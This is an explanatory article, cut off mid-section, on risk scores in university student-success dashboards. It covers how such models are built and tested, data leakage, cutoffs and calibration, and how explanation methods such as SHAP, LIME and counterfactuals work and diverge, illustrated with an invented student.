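# Explainable risk scores in student-success dashboards: trust, law and ethics in higher education

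## What is a student-success dashboard, and how does it arrive at a risk score?

A student-success dashboard brings together on one screen the data a university already holds about a student, including grades, enrolments, fee records and activity in the online course system. Many dashboards also show a risk score, a model's estimate of the probability that the student will fail, drop out or not graduate. The score usually appears as a colour or a label such as low, moderate or high. The main users are academic advisors, who counsel students on courses, progress and support. Researchers class these dashboards as a form of learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students to understand and improve their learning.

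### One advising meeting

Suppose a professor at a Latin American university is meeting one of the 20 to 30 students she advises. The university offers four 15-minute advising sessions a year. Students who are doing well must attend two, but this student must attend all four because he failed a course last semester. *LADA*, a paper about the advising dashboard of the same name, describes this setting and one other.

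A professor and a student are choosing his courses for next semester. A traffic light at the top of the screen shows his "chance of success", and a second indicator beside it shows the quality of the prediction. The designers note that other risk tools tend to leave out this second indicator. Cards below show his record, and the professor can add or remove them. When she adds a course to the plan, the light updates. The software calculates his chance of success from the records of earlier students. It groups them by their grades and the courses they took, finds the group most similar to him, and takes the share of that group who passed every course they had signed up for. If 8 in 10 did, the software puts his chance at 80%. A student with an unusual record has few close matches, so the software uses a broader, less similar group.

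The professor decides what to do next. She may suggest a lighter plan or give study tips, and if the trouble turns out to be illness or a family problem, she refers him to the university's well-being service. Other tools show the pair different information. *AdVizor* (2024), for instance, presents a system that generates many possible futures for a student and lets the advisor explore them during the session.

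Advisors often use a dashboard before any meeting, to decide which students to contact. Kyte, Atkins and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Tools on Advising Practice and Student Support*, studied a large American public university where about 150 advisors serve about 40,000 students, and each advisor typically has hundreds. The university's home-built dashboard lets advisors filter to their own caseload and see how many risk factors, such as a falling grade average, each student has. This count involves no estimated probability, so a dashboard can flag students without a predictive model.

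All of these tools show their results to advisors. A student-facing tool shows the warning to the student, who may well be alone when it arrives. An advisor can discount a red light because she knows the student has just changed programme, whereas the student has only the light and whatever advice the university attached to it. De Laet (2023), in *Een kritisch constructief perspectief op Learning Analytics*, a Dutch-language essay by an engineering educator at KU Leuven in Belgium, describes the advisor as someone who has a relationship of trust with the student and no role in grading that would undermine it.

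### From Course Signals to the campus platform

The best-known early system, Signals (later Course Signals), showed its ratings directly to students. Purdue University in Indiana piloted it in 2007, and it later reached nearly 100 courses and over 23,000 students, according to *Signals at Purdue*, a conference notice from EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education. According to the university's press release, *Purdue-developed student intervention tech available nationally*, red meant a high likelihood of failing the course, yellow a potential problem and green a high likelihood of success, and the first warning could come in the second week of term. Students saw the light in the online course system and received it by email. Arnold and Matthew Pistilli, who presented the system to researchers in 2012, listed its inputs as grades, demographic characteristics, academic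 history and effort, with activity in the course system used as a proxy for effort. Campus Technology's profile *Purdue University* (2011) adds that the algorithm gave weight to visits to a help centre or an instructor's office hours. Purdue sold the product nationally through SunGard Higher Education, a software company, and its claims about retention were later disputed on methodological grounds.

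Commercial products then shifted towards use by staff. The education company EAB sells Navigate, which combines risk scores with advising tools such as appointments, notes and alerts. At some universities, Navigate has used race as an input to its scores. Civitas Learning is another vendor of such products.

KU Leuven moved more slowly and built its own dashboards. Its first advisor dashboard, LISSA, described in *Learning analytics dashboards to support adviser-student dialogue* (2018), showed grades, study progress and a comparison with peers, but no prediction. Scheers and De Laet later designed dashboards around a black-box model, one too complex for its users to follow, in *Interactive and Explainable Advising Dashboard Opens the Black Box* (2021). De Laet reports that the early research led the university to make learning analytics a policy priority and to roll the dashboards out across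 the institution. She advises universities to gain experience first with tools that only describe data, because predictive tools meet more resistance.

Adoption is hard to measure. Kyte and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American universities using software to identify students at risk rose from 50% in 2013 to 84% in 2015. The two figures come from separate publications, so some of the rise may reflect differences in who responded. They also cite a 2021 survey in which more than 80% of institutions had adopted technology to manage advising caseloads, a broader category than risk prediction. More recent numbers come from suppliers. *Empowering Advisors, Supporting Students*, published by the American nonprofit DataKind, introduces Edvise, a free platform that builds a predictive model for each college. More than 50 institutions were using it in 2025, with a target of 100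 by the end of that year. DataKind mentions advisors with caseloads of 350 or more, which explains much of the demand.

By 2026 the aim had shifted from raising alerts to acting on them. Bay (2026), in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success*, reports that Austin Community College in Texas was releasing a first version of an AI platform to roughly 46,000 students that autumn, supported by an $875,000 grant. The college's chancellor said the goal was that when a poor grade is entered, the student gets a notice with tutoring slots they can book immediately.

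Language models mostly help with tasks other than computing the score. They can draft an email to a flagged student, summarize years of advising notes, or answer questions about deadlines at any hour. The score itself still tends to come from older statistical methods applied to tables of records, and the dropout studies of 2025 and 2026 rely largely on logistic regression and ensembles of decision trees.

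### From old records to one number

In *Predicting Student Dropout in Higher Education*, Aulck, Velagapudi and colleagues (2016) built a model of this kind from University of Washington records. Their choices illustrate the decisions involved in building one.

They first needed an outcome to predict, and they chose whether a student had failed to earn a degree within six calendar years of first enrolling. They collected the data in 2013 and wanted a full six years for everyone, so the latest entrants they could use were those of 2006. Whether a student returns for the second year is known much sooner, but it is a different outcome, and a "high risk" label looks the same on screen for both.

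Their inputs were race, gender, date of birth, residency, admission test scores where available, and the transcript from the student's first term. They had no data on students' finances, although they understood money to be a large part of why students leave. Inputs tend to be whatever data the registrar already holds. An input can also predict well but be useless in a conversation with a student. De Laet's example is age, which a student cannot change.

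Training is the search for the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, the simplest common method, the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of leaving. The odds are the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Here is an invented model with only three inputs:

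log-odds of leaving = −2.5 + 0.8 × failed courses + 0.5 × weeks without a login + 0.6 if fees are unpaid

Lena, an invented student, has failed 2 courses, has not logged in for 1 week and has unpaid fees. Her log-odds are −2.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.2. This converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 0.55, so her risk score is 55%. A student with no failures, no missed weeks and no debt has log-odds of −2.5 and a score of about 8%.

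Each failed course multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.2, but the effect in percentage points depends on the student's starting risk. A first failure takes the student with the clean record from 8% to 15%. A third would take Lena from 55% to 73%. Real models have many more inputs. Ensembles of decision trees also combine the predictions of many small trees, so their arithmetic can't be written out in one line.

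### Testing, and the problem of leakage

A model usually performs better on the students it was trained on than on new ones, so developers hold some students back to test it. Aulck and colleagues held out a random 30%. Their best model classified 67% of those students correctly. Random guessing would average 50%, because they had balanced the sample so that half had left and half had graduated. The model's AUC was 0.73. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen student who left a higher score than a randomly chosen student who graduated, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

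A random holdout is still an easier test than real use. At Washington, the share of entrants who left without a degree fell from 27.6% for the class of 1998 to 20.2% for the class of 2006, and the year of first enrolment was one of the stronger single predictors. With a random split, the model trains on the outcomes of the test students' own classmates. Those outcomes don't exist yet when an advisor looks at this year's entrants. A fairer test is to train the model on earlier cohorts and use it to score a later one.

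How well a model predicts dropout also depends on when the prediction is made. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, found an AUC 20% higher at the end of the second year than at enrolment. By then, many of the students who were going to leave have already left.

Leakage is the error of giving a model information that was recorded after the outcome was decided. Hugo Paz's *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists typical cases, such as a final grade average, the total number of terms enrolled, and a flag for whether the student ever dropped out. These inputs predict outcomes very well in past students' records, but they don't exist yet for a student in her second month.

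Paz (2025), in *When Administrative Networks Fail*, predicted dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students using data from their first three semesters. The first version of the model had a perfect AUC of 1.00, which he traced to two columns in the data. One recorded whether the student was still enrolled after the three semesters; none of the students marked as enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others. The second recorded graduation. After he removed both columns, the AUC was 0.978.

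That is still remarkably high, and there is some reason for suspicion. The most important input in the corrected model, with about three times the weight of the next, was the date of the student's last activity. If Paz counted only activity up to the end of the third semester, as his rules require, the date is a legitimate signal, though perhaps one that mostly identifies students who have already left. If he took the date from the full record, the model was using information from after the point of prediction. He tested on cohorts held out of training, which is better than a random split, but the training set for each test included cohorts that enrolled later than the one tested.

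The highest figure comes from Morocco, where *A Modular and Explainable Machine Learning Pipeline for Student Dropout Prediction* (2025) reported an AUC of 0.993 using 17,883 student records. Accuracy is a different measure, and the reported figures imply that it was about 97% on the test students. The strongest input, with more than twice the weight of the number of courses passed, was the end date of a pre-registration hold, an administrative block that can stop a student from enrolling until someone clears it. That date may well depend on whether the student came back to clear the hold. The team split students at random and set no cutoff date for each student's record. When they repeated the exercise on a public Portuguese dataset with no hold data, the AUC was 0.922, but the students and country were also different, so we can't tell whether the missing hold data caused the drop.

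A third cause of near-perfect scores, which can occur even when no column looks suspicious, is having the same students in both the training and test sets. *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026), from the University of Dunaújváros in Hungary, shows this with 1,851 students who each had one row of data per semester. The inputs were only background facts that stay the same, such as place of residence. When rows were split at random, one type of model reached an AUC of 1.000 by the sixth semester because it was matching students to their own rows in the training data. When each student's rows were kept in a single set, the same types of model scored far lower. Logistic regression using full city names fell from 0.812 to 0.556, which is close to guessing. Of eight recent dropout studies the article screened, five clearly stated when the prediction was made, but only one of them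 also had a clear test on a separate later cohort.

Leakage may explain the results near 99%. It seems the most likely explanation for the Moroccan figure, but nobody has shown it. A simple check would be to freeze every record on a fixed day, drop the hold dates, and score the next cohort. The Moroccan team wrote that such tests on the hold dates were necessary, but reported none. Another possibility is that the model had most of each student's transcript to work with, in which case the result would be genuine but the score would come too late to help anyone.

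### Where to draw the line

To turn a probability into a flag, the university has to choose a cutoff, the score above which a student counts as at risk. Suppose a model scores 1,000 students, of whom 200 will leave, and flags 250 at the chosen cutoff.

| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 130 (false alarms) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 80 (missed students) | 670 | 750 |
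| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a student who is flagged but goes on to succeed. (Papers that count success as the positive outcome call this a false negative, which causes confusion.) A missed student is one who is not flagged and goes on to fail or leave. Here the model flags 60% of the leavers, and slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. Picking students at random would be much worse, since only one flag in five would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the model identifies leavers. The model is right about 790 students out of 1,000, while a model that flagged nobody would be right about 800.

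A lower cutoff would catch some of the 80 missed students and raise more false alarms. Statistics alone can't determine the right cutoff, which depends on how bad it is to miss a student compared with making a needless phone call, and on how many calls the staff can make. An advisor using this model for 350 students would have nearly 90 flags to follow up. The Moroccan team chose the cutoff with the best F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of leavers caught. They also argued that universities should set cutoffs by explicitly weighing the consequences of each kind of error, which the F1 score does not do.

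A risk score can mislead even when it ranks students correctly. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the students given a score of 30% do leave. Halving every score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but every score would be wrong. The Washington model was trained on a balanced sample in which half the students had left without a degree, compared with about 23.5% across the university. A student whom that model scores at 50% would therefore have a true risk of around 24%. Developers can correct for this, but an advisor cannot tell from the screen whether they did.

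The dashboard then displays the score as a colour. With a cutoff of 50%, Lena is flagged and may appear in the same red as a student at 95%. A student at 49% appears in another colour, although his score is almost the same as Lena's.

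## What can a dashboard explain about a score, and what can it not?

Lena's screen shows 55% in red. If she or her advisor asks for an explanation, the request could mean any of three things.

People asking about a score may want to know which records the university used, which outcome the score predicts, how often it is wrong, and what the university will do with it. Developers can provide this kind of transparency without showing anybody the model's arithmetic. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, point out that some researchers who study how people use computers think users need to understand the training data, the performance figures and the level of uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers tend to concentrate on the model's inner workings.

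They may want a model they can follow. Lena's has three weights and a constant, so anyone with a calculator can reproduce her score.

Or they may want the reasons for this one score. When the model is a black box, developers have to produce those reasons afterwards with a separate method, so researchers call them post-hoc explanations.

A university can offer any of these without the others. It can publish a full account of its data and purpose and still run a model that nobody can follow. A vendor can sell a plain logistic regression and keep the weights secret, in which case the advisor sees no more than she would with a neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accordingly counts two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for a human to comprehend, and proprietary ones. Better explanation software does little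 about secrecy, which is a matter for contracts and for the law. (European data-protection law sets its own standard for what a university must tell a student.)

### The case for models people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to use interpretable models in high-stakes settings instead of explaining black boxes. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, but her argument also applies to student-success dashboards. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong in some places, and the user can't tell where.

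Even an imitation that matches a model's predictions can explain them wrongly, because it may reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An imitation of a student-risk model could likewise attribute a score to a student's home district when the real model uses only grades.

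She also points out that people often know things that aren't in the database, which matters in advising. Suppose Lena's advisor knows that Lena spent her week without a login in hospital. If the advisor can see the weights, she can remove the 0.5 for that week and see the risk fall from 55% to about 43%. With a black box, she would have to guess how much that week had raised the score.

An interpretable model can be a good deal richer than Lena's. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, which has the form

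g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability, g converts it to log-odds, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve for one input. Unlike the single weight in Lena's formula, a curve could rise steeply at the first failed course and flatten after the third. To score a student, the software reads each curve at her value for that input and adds the results. The breakdown on screen therefore shows the model's actual calculation rather than an approximation of it.

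Dsilva, Schleiss and Stober (2023), in *Trustworthy Academic Risk Prediction with Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested an explainable boosting machine on 31,284 student records from the Open University in Britain. The training procedure builds small decision trees on one input at a time, in rotation, and averages them into curves. It then adds terms for the pairs of inputs that interact most. Throughout the course, the model's weekly predictions were about as accurate as those of logistic regression, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a neural network. Only a single decision tree did worse. In week 20 the strongest predictor of dropout was lateness, the share of deadlines a student had missed. Missing fewer than a fifth of deadlines lowered a student's score by about 1, and missing many raised it.

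The curve for lateness is easy to read and matches what a teacher would expect. But the model had 30 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, forty terms in all. Rudin herself cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and it seems unlikely that an advisor with a 15-minute appointment would work through all forty. In practice she would see only the top few, which would give her an accurate but partial explanation of the score.

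### How much accuracy is at stake?

Nagy and Molontay (2023), by contrast, argue in *Interpretable Dropout Prediction* that complex models predict better and that post-hoc tools make them understandable, so a university no longer has to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

The data came from 8,508 students at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, and the inputs were mostly school grades and leaving-exam scores. The models were trained on students who enrolled from 2013 to 2016 and tested on the 2017 entrants. The best black-box model, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.774. An explainable boosting machine reached 0.760 and logistic regression 0.734. XGBoost, another tree-based method, scored 0.732, slightly below logistic regression.

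In the largest comparison, *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues used records of 331,254 Virginia community college students to compare how well six kinds of model predicted who would earn a credential within six years. They summarize the results in Education Next's *Big Data on Campus*. The AUC ranged from 0.88 for ordinary linear regression to 0.90 for XGBoost. At a college of 33,000 students, linear regression would correctly predict the outcome for about 27,119, and XGBoost for about 681 more.

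The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Linear regression on the whole sample with simple inputs had an AUC of 0.76. The AUC rose to 0.81 when the researchers reshaped the sample to resemble currently enrolled students, and to 0.88 when they added richer inputs, such as term-by-term grades.

These results suggest a small trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for student records, with the simplest model scoring 0.02 to 0.04 AUC below the best one. In Budapest, the explainable boosting machine recovered about two thirds of that gap. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. In her view, being able to read a model also helps developers fix the data and so improve the next version. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came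 from understanding the results and reprocessing the records.

An interpretable model therefore looks like the sensible default for a university building its own from the registrar's tables. The case for a black box is stronger when the data are raw behavioural records, such as a stream of clicks on videos and quizzes, because neural networks can pick up patterns that nobody has defined in advance. It is also stronger when the university has already bought one. Most models used in American higher education are proprietary, according to Bird and colleagues.

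Their comparison also showed a problem for explanations of any kind, because models that were about equally accurate picked out different students. XGBoost placed at high risk only 60% of the students whom linear regression did. Linear and logistic regression had 86% of their riskiest tenth in common. A neural network put half of the students in a random forest's riskiest tenth into a different tenth. So an explanation of why Lena is on the list applies only to the model that produced it, and another model with about the same overall accuracy might have left her off.

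### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

If Lena's formula is hidden and her advisor can only enter a student's data and read off the risk, four techniques can still produce reasons for the score. Their answers differ somewhat because each technique examines a different aspect of the model's behavior.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known explanation method. It divides the gap between Lena's prediction and an average student's among the model's inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among players according to what each contributed.

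Say that the average student has 0.5 failed courses and 0.4 weeks without a login, and that a quarter of students have unpaid fees. Putting those averages into the formula gives −2.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.15 = −1.75, a risk of about 15%. Lena's log-odds are 0.2, so there is 1.95 to divide. The share of input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have Lena's values and the rest have average values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i switches from its average value to Lena's. The first bracket is a weight that makes the total an average over every order in which the inputs could be switched.

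Take failed courses. The other two inputs form four possible groups:

| Inputs already at Lena's values | Weight | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −1.75 | −0.55 | 1.2 |
| Weeks without a login | 1/6 | −1.45 | −0.25 | 1.2 |
| Unpaid fees | 1/6 | −1.30 | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1/3 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

The share for failed courses is 1.2. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the week without a login and 0.45 for the unpaid fees. The three shares add up to 1.95, as they must.

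All this machinery looks excessive when the change is 1.2 in every row. That happens because Lena's model is a plain sum, and for a plain sum there is a shortcut: multiply the weight by the difference between Lena's value and the average, as in 0.8 × (2 − 0.5). The averaging starts to matter when inputs interact, or when the dashboard shows percentages. Switched first, Lena's failed courses raise the risk from 15% to 37%, which is 22 points. Switched last, they raise it from 27% to 55%, which is 28. The Shapley average is 25 points, with 6 for the missed week and 9 for the fees, and together they cover the 40 points between 15% and 55%. (Real software usually averages over many actual students instead of using one average student, which would shift the percentages a little.)

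Three inputs make eight groups, but thirty make more than a billion, so software has to estimate. Cohausz, in *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, sets out how KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, does it. The program draws a sample of groups and fills in the inputs outside each group with values from the data. It records the model's predictions and fits a linear model to them, whose coefficients are the estimated shares. A group of size k out of M inputs gets the weight

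(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different groups of that size. Very small and very large groups count most, because they show most clearly what one input does by itself or on top of everything else. With ten inputs, a group of one has 70 times the weight of a group of five.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It is based on the idea that a complicated model may look simple if one examines only a small part of it.

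For Lena, the program would invent a few thousand students who resemble her: one with a single failed course, one with two weeks away, one whose fees are paid. It runs each of them through the model and gives more weight to those most like Lena. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, L measures how badly g matches f's predictions for the invented students, π sets how much closeness to Lena counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the list of reasons short.

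For Lena, LIME would give roughly 20 percentage points for each failed course, 12 for each week without a login and 15 for unpaid fees. SHAP gave the missed week only 6 points. Both figures are right, because LIME estimates how one missed week more or less would change the score of a student like Lena, while SHAP compares the one week she missed with the 0.4 weeks that the average student missed. An advisor who sees "login gap: 12" on one screen and "login gap: 6" on another is unlikely to work out why they differ.

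LIME also depends on settings that its user rarely sees, most importantly how close a student must be to count as "similar". The standard software sorts numbers into bands, so a mark of 87 might become "between 80 and 95". Nagy and Molontay found the bands confusing and recommend SHAP for individual students, partly because earlier work had found it more stable.

### Counterfactuals and what-if simulation

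SHAP and LIME show which inputs raised or lowered a score, but not what would change it. One student in Nagy and Molontay's study had 87 points in mathematics, and both methods marked this as lowering the predicted chance of graduating. Neither showed whether 87 was too low or too high.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly, by giving the smallest change in the inputs that would change the prediction. Cavus and Kuzilek, in *The Actionable Explanations for Student Success Prediction Models*, define it as the altered student x′ that minimizes

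L[ f(x′), y′ ] + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the outcome one wants, L is a penalty for missing it, and d is the distance between the altered student and the real one, x.

To fall below the 50% cutoff, Lena needs log-odds below zero, and hers are 0.2. One week fewer without a login would bring her risk to 43%, paid fees would bring it to 40%, and one failed course fewer would bring it to 35%, though she can't undo a failed course. Any of the three would take her below the cutoff. Which change is the "smallest" depends on how the developer measures distance, such as whether logging in for another week counts as a bigger step than paying a bill.

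Real models give many more answers than three. Cavus and Kuzilek applied four methods to 12 Open University students whom a model expected to fail. The methods produced 191, 120, 39 and 19 counterfactuals. Cavus and Kuzilek regard a larger number as an advantage because it offers alternatives, but Nagy and Molontay see it as the main difficulty because nobody knows which one to show. The method that produced 19 changed a single input each time, which a student could at least understand. Another looked for the most similar students with the desired prediction and proposed changing nearly nine inputs at once.

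That last method, called WhatIf, is easily confused with what-if simulation, in which the user does the searching. She moves a slider or ticks a box, and the software reruns the model and shows the new score. The traffic light that updates when a professor adds a course to a student's plan works this way, and later dashboards at KU Leuven put such a control beside an explanation of the score.

Simulation has one advantage over the other techniques, which is that it involves no second model, so the new number is exactly what the risk model would give. If Lena's advisor marks her fees as paid, her risk falls from 55% to about 40%, a drop of about 15 points, although SHAP attributed only 9 points to the fees. The difference arises because SHAP compares Lena with an average in which a quarter of students owe money, while the simulation compares her with someone who owes nothing.

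The slider is limited because it changes one input and holds the others fixed, whereas in real life they usually change together. A user can also create a hypothetical student unlike any in the records. The model will still produce a score, with nothing on the screen to show that it is a guess.

### Do the explanations agree with one another?

For Lena, we can check every explanation against the formula, but with a black-box model we have nothing comparable to check against, so it is hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Pinto and Paquette propose that a useful explanation must be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model actually does, and intelligible to the person reading it. They add that an explanation can hardly be faithful if it is unstable, that is, if it gives different reasons for similar students.

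One way to check explanations of a score is to use artificial data, where the real effects are known. In *Towards Real Interpretability of Student Success Prediction*, Cohausz generated 10,000 artificial students with 26 yes-or-no inputs whose effects on dropout she had chosen. A neural network learned to predict the outcome with 99.5% accuracy. She then used LIME to pick out the ten most important inputs for each of the 318 test students whom the network expected to drop out. For inputs with simple effects, LIME always got the direction right. But it never picked one input that lowered the risk, and it once picked an input that had no effect. It also missed two inputs that mattered only in combination. Some omissions are to be expected with a limit of ten, but missing the combination is more worrying because students' troubles often interact. For example, a long commute may be harmless until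 a student also has a job.

The other approach is to apply several explainers to the same model and see whether they agree. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, did this for five online courses run by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. For each course they trained a neural network to predict who would pass, using 42 measures of behaviour per week, such as the number of sessions and the share of videos watched. They then explained the predictions for 100 students in each course with five methods:

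- LIME
- two versions of SHAP
- DiCE, which generates a varied set of counterfactuals
- CEM, which looks for what has to be absent for the prediction to stay the same

The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, as they should, and DiCE came fairly close to them. LIME's results were far from all the others. In the course examined most closely, LIME put all the weight on a few measures from the second half of term, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. In a plot of all the explanations, the points clustered by explainer, not by course. The choice of explainer therefore affected the listed reasons more than the course's subject did, even between subjects as different as signal processing and African cities.

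I would not read this disagreement as proof that four of the five methods are wrong. They measure different things, and to compare them the researchers had to convert each result into an importance score between 0 and 1, which dropped the information on whether an input helped or hurt. To find out which method was best, they also checked whether the explanations picked up known links between weeks, where one topic depends on an earlier one. All three methods they tested did so partially for week 5, but LIME missed the links for week 9. Methods can agree more when a model has few inputs. For four example students in Budapest, whose model had 11 inputs, SHAP and LIME agreed on which inputs mattered and in which direction.

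Most of these comparisons look at a finished course, but advisors need reasons during the term. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) tracked explanations through a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, using data from 42 assessments and 244 students over four semesters. They trained the model on the first three semesters and tested it on the fourth. After 24 assessments, it identified 19 of the 24 students who would finish below a C, with one false alarm.

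They explained its predictions with DiCE and a version of SHAP each time a new mark arrived. Each method's ranking of the assessments grew closer to its final ranking as the term went on. Some of that was inevitable, because by the last week both lists contain the same 42 items. The order of the items is better evidence. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was around 0.4 between SHAP's mid-term and final rankings, and around 0.6 for DiCE.

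The two methods agreed less as the data accumulated. By the end, almost no assessment held the same position in both rankings. Matching exact positions is a strict test when there are 42 of them, since swapping two neighbours counts as a disagreement. But the rank correlation was also only about 0.2, which means the methods put roughly 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

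The two methods did agree that early homework mattered most across the class. But for any one student, DiCE's ranking matched its own ranking for the whole class in only about one position out of forty, which is what chance would give. A poster of "the top five risk factors in this course" may therefore be accurate about the course but useless to the student reading it. Lu and colleagues advise instructors to act on the assessments that both methods pick out for a student and, where there are none, to choose one method's results. They note that agreement between the methods does not show that an assessment causes the result.

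Explanations can also change from one year's students to the next. Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable learning analytics*, used SHAP rankings to see which predictors stayed important across cohorts, so that teachers could base study advice on those. This is a sensible precaution, because a university that retrains its model every summer could otherwise give two students with identical records, a year apart, different reasons for the same score.

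### Why the model's reasons may not be the student's

Even if every method gave the same faithful account of the model, it would explain only the model. Cohausz uses an invented student, Alice, whom a model expects to drop a course, to separate three steps that people tend to treat as one.

The first step is to know which inputs matter. LIME shows that Alice's risk is high because she is taking three other courses. The second step is to know what would change the prediction. A counterfactual might show that dropping one of the three courses would be enough to change it. The third step is to know why the courses matter. Two of them cover related material, so they add to Alice's workload but also help her understand the course she is struggling with. The other course only adds work. Good advice would be to drop that one, but the first two steps don't guarantee that the software will choose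 it.

Lena's fees show the same gap. Paying the bill takes the displayed risk from 55% to 40%, and that is a true statement about the model. Whether it does anything for Lena depends on why students with unpaid fees tend to leave:

- The university may block them from enrolling until they pay. Then paying really does remove the obstacle.
- They may be short of money in general, and working long hours to cover the rent. Then a one-off payment helps a little, and the rest of the problem stays.
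- They may have already decided to leave and see no point in paying. Then the bill is a symptom, and settling it changes the number on the screen and nothing else.

All three stories would leave the same pattern in the records, and the model would learn the same weight of 0.6 from each. An advisor could find out which one applies by asking.

In a published model from a technical university in Budapest, a history exam score between 80 and 100 raised a student's predicted chance of graduating. A score above 100, which was possible only on the advanced paper, lowered it. Nagy and Molontay suspect that students who prepared for advanced history had less time for mathematics, which counts for more there. A student who read the explanation literally would conclude that knowing less history would have improved her chance of graduating.

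Counterfactuals carry the greatest risk here because they look like advice. Cavus and Kuzilek tried to hold fixed what a student cannot change, including earlier marks, which left little to alter beyond the number of credits and five click counts. Their example is a student who could pass by getting better marks or by clicking more often in the discussion forum. Clicking may well correlate with passing, since engaged students click more, but it is much harder to believe that a failing student could pass by clicking more.

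Interpretable models can also mislead readers about students. In the Budapest logistic regression, the weights for history and Hungarian exam scores were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both scores are correlated with the school grade average, which was also in the model. When Nagy and Molontay kept only one of the three at a time, each had a clearly positive weight. Someone reading the original formula could wrongly conclude that neither subject matters.

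Cohausz's remedy for the third step is to bring in social science. Researchers would group students with similar explanations, look up what is known about the factors involved, draw a diagram of what they think causes what, and test it with a regression. The result depends on the diagram, which will omit any cause that nobody thought of or that the university never recorded. An experiment is more convincing where possible. For example, a university could test whether unpaid bills drive students out by offering to clear them for a randomly chosen half of those who owe money, then comparing how many in each half return.

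### Explanations written by a language model

Most students cannot use a log-odds of 0.45, so designers might want to have a language model turn the SHAP values into a friendly paragraph. Pinto and Paquette suggest that language models might also let teachers and students ask follow-up questions, but they did not test this.

Their distinction matters because an explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful to the model, and fluent writing only makes it easier to understand. For example, an invented message to Lena might read: "Your risk is high because you are struggling with your workload and with money. Paying your fees will put you back on track." The message is clear, but the model has no input for workload, and unpaid fees may have nothing to do with being short of money. The second sentence also promises that paying the fees will help, when the model only gives unpaid fees a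 weight in calculating the score.

Polishing the wording of an explanation can also hide faults in the model. Pinto and Paquette observe that a faithful explanation that makes no sense is a sign that something is wrong with the model. For example, the Moroccan system relied most heavily on the end date of a pre-registration hold, and a reader of the raw list might have asked why that date was there. A language model could easily reword it as "delays in completing your registration", which would no longer seem odd.

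Some errors are easy to prevent. The software can put the inputs, directions and numbers into a fixed template and let the language model set only the tone, or it can compare the finished text with the SHAP values before anyone sees it. Developers can also use a test that Pinto and Paquette describe, in which people read an explanation and then predict the model's output for a new case. If the text misreports the model, their predictions should be wrong. None of these measures would catch the promise about the fees, because the model's output does fall when the bill is paid.

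## Do interactive explanations make people trust the predictions, and should they?

Suppose the explanation on Lena's screen is faithful to the model, and her advisor can tick a box to see the score with the fees paid. Designers of such dashboards expect the advisor to trust this score more than a bare red light. Their argument runs like this:

1. Advisors distrust a score they cannot account for.
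2. Reasons let them check the score against what they already know about students.
3. A control they can move lets them probe the model beyond the listed reasons.
4. Once they have checked and probed, they come to rely on it.

In small studies with advisors, researchers have tested the claim about distrust, with mixed results, and watched people check and probe the predictions. Experiments on reliance have mostly used students or members of the public, who had no students to advise. No study discussed here followed one group of advisors through all four steps.

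Some papers assume that model explanations build trust. *Learning analytics dashboard* (2022) does so even though the dashboard it describes was still in trials. *Use of Predictive Analytics within Learning Analytics Dashboards*, a review of earlier systems, found that the systems flagged students at risk without explaining the model, and that evaluations covered functions and usability.

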